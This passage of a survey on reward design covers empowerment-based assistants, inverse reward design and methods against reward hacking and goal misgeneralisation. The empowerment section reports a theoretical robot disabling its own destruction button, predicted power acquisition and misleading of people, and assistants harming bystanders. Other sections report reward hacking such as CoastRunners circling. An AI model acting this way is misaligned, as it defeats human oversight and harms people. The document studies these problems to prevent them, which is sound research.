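Correcting a reward can also be confusing, because the error may be in the reconstruction rather than in the written reward. If the designer sees her robot break the vase and raises the penalty from 4 to 40, the robot's behavior doesn't change, and she may conclude that the penalty is still too low. She can check for this problem before the robot moves by calculating the written and reconstructed rewards for the same stored states and looking for large differences. In the evenly balanced example, the two differ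 by 4 in every state with a broken vase. The check can't reveal anything she left out of the written reward, as Alice left out lava.

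## Can an agent help people without learning what they want?

Guidance and task rewards both depend on someone stating what they want, and people leave things out. Another proposal keeps an objective that doesn't depend on a particular task, but applies it to the person instead of the agent. The assistant tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next, and the person decides how to use that influence.

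### Measuring influence

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure, called empowerment, in *Empowerment* because designers had to devise and adjust a new utility function for every system they built. The researchers looked for something that many useful things have in common. Money, for example, gives a person more options, and players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available.

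Counting actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of *n* actions and "receives" whatever its sensors show *n* steps later. Its empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}_t=\max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing the actions, so it describes what an agent could do from its current position, not what it is likely to do. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes empowerment as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world.

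Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* that if the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can wait or move in four directions. Its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, on open floor, 1.58 bits in a corner, and 0 with boxes on every side.

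The designer has to choose how many steps the agent looks ahead, called the horizon. With enough steps, an agent can reach almost anywhere from almost anywhere, so every position looks equally good. Schneider and colleagues found this on a small grid with a horizon of 32 steps. They instead combine several horizons using a discount factor, which the designer must also choose.

Empowerment also does not depend on whether an agent's influence is useful. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that lives in darkness but can produce a flash of light and see it. Maximising empowerment would preserve both its eyes and the flash, even if the flash served no purpose.

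### Skill discovery as self-empowerment

Eysenbach and colleagues note that DIAYN can be interpreted as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills. Replacing the action sequence in the formula for empowerment with the skill *z* gives I(S;Z), the mutual information that DIAYN is designed to increase. However, DIAYN fixes the probabilities of its skills instead of searching for the best ones.

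This interpretation raises a concern about agents that acquire influence for its own sake. An agent with an ordinary reward may gather resources because they help with its task, but an agent that maximises its own empowerment is rewarded for gaining influence even if no task requires it. The robot that gained by learning to break a vase would have gained just as much by taking control of a door that people needed to keep open. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn that training an assistant to empower itself would produce a power-seeking agent.

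This concern barely applies to DIAYN's simulated robots. Once an agent's 50 skills are perfectly distinguishable, gaining more influence doesn't increase its reward, and its simulation contains no people to take influence from. The concern is more serious for an agent that has a large range of skills and shares its surroundings with people.

### Clearing a path for someone else

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), describe a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person, but it would need to know where to go. If it moves the objects, the person can walk wherever they like. To encourage the second kind of help, they add the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

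$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets the weight on empowerment.

Du and colleagues ran their first test on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person, who headed straight for a goal whenever possible. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. They compared it with an assistant that used goal inference, keeping a list of possible goals and updating their probabilities as the person moved. The table shows the results of 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre.

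| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the person's goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither did anything more. Defenders of empowerment can therefore answer critics that inferring goals also fails, sometimes half the time. But the person took nearly twice as long with the empowerment assistant as with one that had the right goal on a short list. Du and colleagues accept that goal inference is better when it is accurate. They suggest combining the two methods, since an assistant that switched to empowerment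 when the person got stuck would move the block away.

They also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learned copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how much the lander's final position varied among them. This is a rough substitute because it assumes that random disturbances are equally strong everywhere. A violent gust of wind would scatter the lander's final positions without giving the pilot any more control.

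Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the empowerment term. They also tended to feel more in control, although that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

This is good evidence that the term helped real people, but it didn't replace a task reward, because both copilots were also rewarded for landing in the right place. The researchers also had to tune the weight on empowerment, and chose 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 in simulation. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. That makes sense, because a hovering lander can still go in any direction, and landing removes those options.

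### Learning from what the person does

Random simulations become less informative as the world gets more complicated, and a person won't use most of the options they reveal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore measure effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

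Here *a^H* is the person's action and *s⁺* is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with earlier times more likely. The value is high when the person's current action makes a large difference to what happens later. The assistant doesn't need to know why the person chose that action.

To estimate this, the assistant learns two ways of predicting later states, one that takes the person's action into account and one that doesn't. It learns both by contrast, practising on real pairs of situations and later states mixed with mismatched ones. Apart from a constant, the assistant's reward is then

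$$r\approx\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}$$

where *a^R* is its own action. This has much the same form as the pseudo-reward in DADS, with the person's action in place of the agent's skill.

Myers and colleagues also prove a connection between effective empowerment and the reward the person receives. For a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

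where *J* is the person's average reward and β measures how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones. A high effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. However, the proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, and the average covers a whole range of possible reward functions, spread evenly so that no state is favoured. It doesn't guarantee that a particular person will get what they want.

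In the grid test with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The team then tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The assistant's partner was a program trained by imitation to play like a person. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

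| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Reward inference was hardly better than acting at random in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so outperforming it shows little. The gain of 21% to 40% over the random assistant is more informative.

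These tests all used simulated people, and real people may behave differently. Myers and colleagues list other limits. The assistant has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game, and it has to learn by trial and error while working with them. The method also assumes that the assistant and the person have the same information about the state. An assistant that could restrict what it observes might be able to hack its reward.

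### When the person has already decided

Keeping someone's options open can conflict with letting them choose one. In an invented example, a woman is visiting a harbour town with four places. In one step she can stay where she is or go to any of the others, so her one-step empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. She wants to take the ferry to an island that has only one place and no boat back. A robot controls the gate to the ferry and adds up her empowerment over ten steps, without discounting.

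| Gate | First step | Each later step | Total | Does she reach the island? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 20.0 bits | No |
| Open | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | 2.3 bits | Yes |

A robot that considers only the first step would open the gate, because the ferry is a fifth option. A robot that considers all ten steps would keep it shut, because she would take the ferry and then have no options left. Myers and colleagues recognise this risk. They note that having a child reduces a family's choices of holiday, but that nobody wants an assistant to prevent people from having children.

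Effective empowerment has a different problem. The mutual information between an action and its results can't exceed the uncertainty about the action. If the woman always heads straight for the ferry, her next action is certain, and her effective empowerment is zero whether the gate is open or shut, so the robot has no reason to help her.

Ellis and colleagues make use of this property in a coding assistant. When a programmer is writing something predictable, their effective empowerment is low, so the assistant should write it for them and stop at the next real decision. To create training examples, a language model reads part of a program and finds the longest stretch of the existing continuation that it considers likely enough:

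$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

The ℓs are the program's tokens, and π̂ is the model's estimate of their probability. With η = 4, the stretch as a whole must have a probability above 1 in 16. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch that meets this threshold.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. They didn't know which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. They accepted 8.1% of the trained model's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the trained model.

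The study is encouraging because it involved real people and no task reward, but it is only indirect evidence for empowerment. The method uses a rough estimate of an upper limit on the programmer's empowerment, and it could be described almost as well as writing the obvious part and then stopping. The team also chose the study's value of η after a pilot in which people tended to prefer it. Predicting what someone will write next is also similar to inferring what they want. In the harbour example, this approach would take the woman to the ferry because she was already going there.

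### People the assistant isn't helping

An assistant can also give one person more influence by taking it from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an assistant that serves one user in the presence of a bystander. They define bystander disempowerment as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

where *J_B* is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. The first term is its value with a reference assistant, which acts at random in their experiments, and the second is its value with the trained assistant. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if *D_B* is positive.

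This can detect harm that a list of reachable states would miss. If an assistant carries a bystander to the same room whatever they try to do, the room is still reachable, but the bystander's actions no longer affect where they end up.

Yang and colleagues prove that disempowerment occurs whenever

$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

Here η is how much more often the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user but harm the bystander, summed over the episode with discounting. The bystander loses at least δ_B from each such action, and ε_out is the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. If the assistant makes five extra harmful choices and the bystander loses 0.4 bits from each, the total loss is 2 bits, which is more than gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere can offset. The theorem establishes little more than that the bystander is worse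 off when losses exceed gains, but it shows that the result depends on what the assistant chooses to do, and not only on whether its surroundings allow harmful choices.

To measure how often this happens, they built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated rooms that each contain a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that plan a path to a goal and receive a new goal when they arrive. They generated 100 layouts on a 5 by 5 grid for each of four levels of ability. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to help the user reach their current goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although that assistant's observations include the goal. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

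| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander, though nobody had trained them to. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because letting them out never helped the user.

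The choice of objective made no significant difference to the two weaker assistants but a large difference to the stronger ones. With the empowerment objective, an assistant that could move any box did less harm than one that could only push and pull nearby boxes, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. With goal inference, an assistant that could freeze the bystander disempowered them in almost every layout. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistant with the empowerment objective had less reason to stop the bystander, because it already estimated empowerment as if the bystander would move at random.

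These percentages are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, not the size of the loss. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary life, because three agents in a room of 25 squares are bound to get in one another's way. The rate also depends on the type of layout. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of a further 110 layouts, where agents had to collect a key before entering their goal.

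The researchers tried to fix this by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The method also requires someone to decide how much each person's influence should count, and the assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

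### Counting everyone's goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity ignores people's goals, their mistakes and the distribution of power among them. They propose measuring a person's power by the goals they could achieve:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

*C_g* is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if they wanted to, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more, and the favoured value is 2. With that value, two goals that a person can certainly reach give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0.

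A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer someone as many options as possible. A robot using this measure would stop adding options when extra ones began to cause too many mistakes. The best number of options in the model is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β again measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six.

Heitzig and Potham then combine people's power in a way that prioritizes those who have least. When their inequality parameter ξ is 2, no gain to three people who start with 1 bit of power each would justify taking a fourth person's only bit. A robot with this objective would therefore have to count a bystander's loss as well as the user's gain.

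Even so, aiming the objective at people doesn't remove the concern about the agent's own influence. In most versions of one of the researchers' models, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help, but it usually lets them pause it. The researchers also predict that a robot might acquire more power than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand, and that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if this helped people achieve more. These predictions come from theory and small models, and nobody has yet tested them with a trained agent.

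The new measure also doesn't settle the ferry case, because going to the island still rules out most of the goals the woman might have had. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot first counts all possible goals equally, then gives more weight to those the person seems to have, but this would still require the robot to infer what the person wants.

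## How does inverse reward design deal with a wrong reward?

An agent can learn something about what a designer wants from the reward function she wrote, even if that function is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design (IRD). An IRD agent treats the function as evidence about the true reward, whereas most agents treat it as the definition of their task. The IRD agent interprets this evidence in light of the environment the designer had in mind when she wrote the function.

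Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the way people interpret remarks. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An IRD agent likewise interprets a reward function by considering why the designer chose it over the others she could have written.

### From a proxy reward to a probability

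IRD begins with a model of how people design rewards. In a *reward design problem*, a term from earlier work by Satinder Singh and colleagues, a designer chooses from a set of proxy rewards. She has a model of the environment where she expects the agent to work, and a model of how the agent will behave there under each proxy. She tries to pick the proxy that leads to the behaviour that scores highest under the true reward.

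In IRD, the agent infers the true reward from the proxy Alice wrote, the environment she wrote it for and the other proxies she could have written. It assumes that designers tend to pick proxies that work well *in the training environment*. The proxy doesn't have to resemble the true reward or work anywhere else. Alice's reward, which ignored lava, is a good proxy by this standard if it got her robot across dirt and grass the way she wanted.

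To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each trajectory ξ, or course of action, by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass. A reward function is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature, and the trajectory's total reward is w·φ(ξ). If the true weights are *w\** and the training environment is *M̃*, the probability that the designer writes the proxy *w̃* is

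$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here φ̃ is the list of average features the agent produces when it follows the proxy in training, so w\*·φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour. β measures how well the designer chooses a proxy. If β is 0, she picks one at random, and if β is large, she almost always picks the best one.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate *w* is the true reward:

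$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\text{proxies}}\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)$$

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the agent sees the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, or the integral if there are infinitely many. The weights she wrote affect the result only through the behaviour they produce in training.

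### An example with lava

Suppose Alice's training map has two equally long routes to the target, one entirely on dirt and the other crossing two cells of grass. She can write a proxy that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one that rewards grass, which sends it across the grass. Neither proxy includes lava. She chooses the first. The robot considers three candidates for the true reward, initially treats them as equally likely, and assumes β is 1.

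| Candidate true reward, per cell | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance that Alice penalises grass | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −1, lava 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Grass −1, lava −10 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Grass +1, lava 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 6% |

If the first candidate is the true reward, the chance that Alice penalises grass is e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻²), or 0.88. The probability of the candidate that favours grass falls from 33% to 6%, because a designer who liked grass would probably have written the other proxy.

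The two candidates that differ only on lava remain equally likely. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the robot always multiplies the lava weight by zero. If the robot had started out thinking the lava-averse candidate nine times less likely than the first, it would still think so. Trusting Alice more, by raising β to 3, lowers the probability of the candidate that favours grass to about 0.1%, but doesn't change the odds between the two lava candidates.

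A robot that takes Alice's proxy literally treats lava as harmless because the proxy gives it no penalty. The IRD robot recognises that it has no evidence about lava, because it connects the proxy to the map Alice wrote it for. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes instead that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. A robot that made this assumption couldn't explain the missing penalty by the fact that Alice's map had no lava.

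### The expensive part of the calculation

In the example, Z(w) is the sum of two numbers. Usually a designer could write infinitely many proxies, and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave. The robot still has to include Z(w). A candidate that gave an extra 5 points to every route would make the numerator 148 times larger, whichever proxy Alice had written. Z(w) grows by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the increase.

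Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In one, they randomly sample a limited number of proxy rewards, work out the behaviour each produces, and sum over only that sample.

The other adds up over trajectories instead of proxies:

$$\hat P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\Big(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}}\,P(w)$$

This is the formula for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do in training under Alice's proxy, then treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. The better it believes she is at designing rewards, the larger β is. The approximation makes sense because IRD uses the proxy only as evidence about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

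### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to decide how to use its probabilities when it plans. It could maximise the expected reward, but this is the same as planning with the average of the candidates' weights, which discards the uncertainty. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10 and +10, the average is 0, so it drives through the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on from the posterior and assume the worst about every state:

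$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i\,w_i^\top\phi(s)$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can take a four-step shortcut with one step on lava or a seven-step detour on dirt. Under Alice's proxy, the shortcut is better, at −4 against −7. If the sample includes the candidate that gives lava an additional −10, the shortcut could be worth −14 while the detour is still worth −7, so the robot takes the detour.

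The formula can pick a different worst candidate for each state. A less pessimistic version picks one for the whole trajectory, but it was much less reliable in a preliminary test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a single sampled candidate then has to be the worst for every type of terrain at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same amount to every route's reward under one candidate doesn't change which route is better under that candidate, but it can change the worst case. In the invented example below, the last two columns show the rewards after subtracting 1 from both routes under candidate A and 3 from both under candidate B.

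| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 1, shifted | Route 2, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Worst case | **2** | 1 | −1 | **0** |

The robot switches from Route 1 to Route 2, even though Route 1 is still better by 4 under candidate A and Route 2 is still better by 1 under candidate B. Just measuring the features from a different zero could cause such a shift.

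The designer therefore has to decide what the robot should compare its options with. If she sets the starting state's reward to zero under every candidate reward function, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain, which could be the most dangerous choice for a car on a motorway. If she uses the average features from training, the robot tends to behave as it would have in training. She can also compare each trajectory with the others available on the same map. The training average worked best in the preliminary test, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

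### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often a robot using IRD and a robot that maximised the proxy literally entered lava.

The simplest test, of negative side effects, gave the robot a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A second test imitated reward hacking by giving the robot two terrain sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as a target on the other.

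Suppose a target is worth 1. A reward based on one sensor, the other or the average of both gives the same results in training, so all three remain equally plausible. If only one sensor detects a target in a cell, that cell could be worth 1, 0 or 0.5, so its worst case is 0. The robot instead goes to a cell where both sensors detect a target, because that cell is worth 1 under all three rewards.

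The IRD robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both tests. But a designer who has forgotten about lava wouldn't have supplied a feature for it. The harder tests therefore replaced the terrain features with 50 numbers per cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to reward targets with 1 and dirt with 0.1, and to give grass −0.2. She could do this in two ways:

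- **Raw observations.** She fits a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets.
- **Classifier features.** She trains a classifier to recognise the three terrains, then assigns a reward to each of its answers.

IRD did about as well with raw observations as in the simpler tests, even though the robot had no lava feature. Many reward functions fitted the training map equally well but assigned different rewards to cells with unfamiliar observations, so the robot avoided those cells.

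With classifier features, both robots did worse. The literal robot was likely to find at least one lava cell that the classifier had mistaken for a target. The IRD robot planned its training behaviour using the classifier's outputs, then had to explain that behaviour with a linear reward on the raw numbers and estimate how uncertain this explanation was. This version is closest to the original story, in which Alice's robot relied on a terrain classifier, so the method was weakest in the situation that motivated it.

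The experiments support the idea, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report how often the robots entered lava, not how much their caution delayed them in reaching the target. The designer was also simulated, so the results can't confirm that people choose proxies the way IRD assumes.

### What IRD needs in order to work

IRD works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. In Lavaland, every candidate is a weighted sum of features. If those features were the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell, probably no weighting would express a preference for dirt over grass and lava. The robot also has to be able to detect when something is new. If lava and dirt produced the same features, every candidate would give them the same reward, and IRD would give the robot no reason to avoid lava.

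The inference requires the robot to solve planning problems, which is slow in complicated environments. It also relies on a simple model of the designer that treats her errors as random, though a real designer might make the same mistake repeatedly.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If no training map contained gold, the robot doesn't know whether gold is good or bad, so it stays away. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

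### Asking the designer to choose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to ask the designer about the reward. In its example, Alice designs a reward for an agent that buys plane tickets. She likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. On her training data, an agent that considers only price picks a $6 flight with a stopover. When she adds a penalty for stopovers, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she thinks she has finished. Nothing in the training data reminded her to penalise overnight flights, and the agent later buys one.

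IRD would leave the agent uncertain about overnight flights, because all it can learn from her final reward is that the $7 flight was the best. To find out more, the agent has to ask about options that aren't the best. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers, one leading to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the $8 flight, which suggests she will pay to avoid flying overnight.

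Such questions can reveal much more than a single choice from a long list. With five possible proxies, learning which one is best distinguishes five cases. Comparing them two at a time can reveal their complete order, which distinguishes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 cases.

The agent picks the question whose answer has the most mutual information with the true reward. This favours questions that Alice would answer consistently but whose answers the agent can't predict. After each answer, the agent updates its probabilities with the IRD formula. It can also ask her to adjust the weights of a few features while it holds the others fixed, perhaps with sliders that show how the behaviour changes.

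Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flights with 20 features and on a gridworld with 20 objects to approach or avoid, using 100 new environments for each. When questions were chosen at random, the agent made better choices in new environments than with plain IRD after as few as five answers to small questions, though it learned more from large questions at the start. Actively choosing the questions improved the results further. The agent could also learn rewards that depended on hundreds of combinations of features, although each question used only a simple weighted sum.

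All the answers came from a program that followed the same model of human choice the agent assumed, so real people would probably be harder to learn from. The questions also don't solve the lava problem, because every answer is about behaviour in the training environment. If lava isn't there, the agent can't learn its weight from the answers. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing training environments that contain the missing features, but a person or program would first have to think of including lava.

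### Writing a separate reward for each environment

Designers usually want one reward function that works in several environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate reward for each environment and use IRD to combine them:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)$$

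If the reward for one environment makes one candidate four times as likely as another, and the reward for a second environment makes it half as likely, the two rewards together make it twice as likely. The rewards can have different weights without contradicting each other, because each is evidence only about good behaviour in its own environment.

Unlike the Lavaland tests, these studies involved real people. Thirty used sliders to design rewards for a gridworld, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a single one and reduced regret, or missed reward, by 69.8% in new environments. In the gridworld study, IRD also improved the single reward, though the separate ones still did better. This is some evidence that treating a person's reward as an observation helps in practice.

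In further gridworld tests, the advantage of writing separate rewards was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two, the trade-off was easy with either method. With all five, participants had to consider every type at once even when they wrote separate rewards. Writing separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

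However, Ratner and colleagues showed the participants the path they wanted the robot to take and asked them to write a reward that produced it. So the study tested whether people could express a given goal, not whether they would remember everything they cared about.

### When the proxy fails in training too

IRD assumes that the proxy reward produces good behaviour in the training environment, but the CoastRunners reward did not. The agent circled the lagoon in the same game OpenAI had trained it on, so an IRD agent given that reward and game would take the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

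*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that the assumption doesn't hold in its test environments either. In one, a simulated pandemic, the proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and the agent keeps strict rules in place when infections are low. In another, automated cars are rewarded for the average speed of traffic, so they block a motorway entrance to stop other cars from joining.

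Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written proxy and learns a correction *g* from people's comparisons:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

A person compares the agent's behaviour under the current proxy reward with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates past decisions. When the person disagrees with the proxy about which behaviour is better, the method could raise the reward for the behaviour they preferred or lower it for the one they rejected. It favours lowering, because many hackable proxies reward some behaviour too much. When the person agrees with the proxy, the method tries to leave the reward unchanged.

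In simulations of pandemic policy, insulin treatment, traffic and tomato watering, this method matched or beat every method Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it against, usually with fewer comparisons. It still did so when the reference policy was random. The comparisons came from a program that used the true reward, and each result is an average of only three runs. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, so the repair hadn't removed every flaw.

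### Preparing for many possible rewards

Recent work has also developed the idea of worst-case planning. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, don't assign probabilities to candidates. They consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is *r* on the states and actions of a reference policy, and train the agent for the worst of them. They show that this amounts to maximising

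$$r\,J-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-J^2}$$

where *J* is the agent's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The term χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. The less the designer trusts the proxy, the more the agent pays for such departures. Relative to the proxy reward, the penalty has a weight of 0.48 when *r* is 0.9 and 3.18 when *r* is 0.3.

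If the reference policy never enters lava, the correlation places no limit on how bad lava could be, so the agent should stay out. The reasoning is much the same as in IRD, except that the reference policy's experience replaces Alice's training map.

Across five test environments, including one for language models, agents trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with an earlier method that also penalised departures from the reference policy. This is partly to be expected, since they were trained for the worst case, but they also remained competitive on the true reward. A version that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features did worse when the true reward included features missing from the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng had to choose *r* by trying several values, and their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment.

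An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese, so ordinary training may not correct this behavior.

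Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the agent on the mazes where it has the most regret. Regret compares the agent with the best it could have done in the same maze, which gives worst-case planning the reference point it needs. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of those mazes. In experiments, existing regret-based methods learned the right goal more often than ordinary training did, but they did not always learn it. The approach needs a reward function that is reliable in the rare mazes, and they cite IRD as a reason to doubt that designers will supply one.

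### Instructions as evidence

Language models often have no written reward to interpret. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that generating text, unlike playing a game, has no built-in measure of success, so developers have to build a reward from data.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over rewards from a model's answers. They compare answers from a model trained to be less toxic with answers from the original model, and look for rewards that explain the difference. As in Lavaland, the candidate rewards are weighted sums of features, and high uncertainty can flag unfamiliar inputs. When they retrained the original model on the average inferred reward, its toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real reward. But the method uses the model's behavior as evidence rather than a reward the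 designer wrote, so it estimates the goal that training produced, which may not be the one the designer intended.

A user's request is closer to a proxy reward than to the true reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's full intent as the true reward and the prompt as the proxy, so an agent that follows the prompt literally can still fail to do what the user intended.

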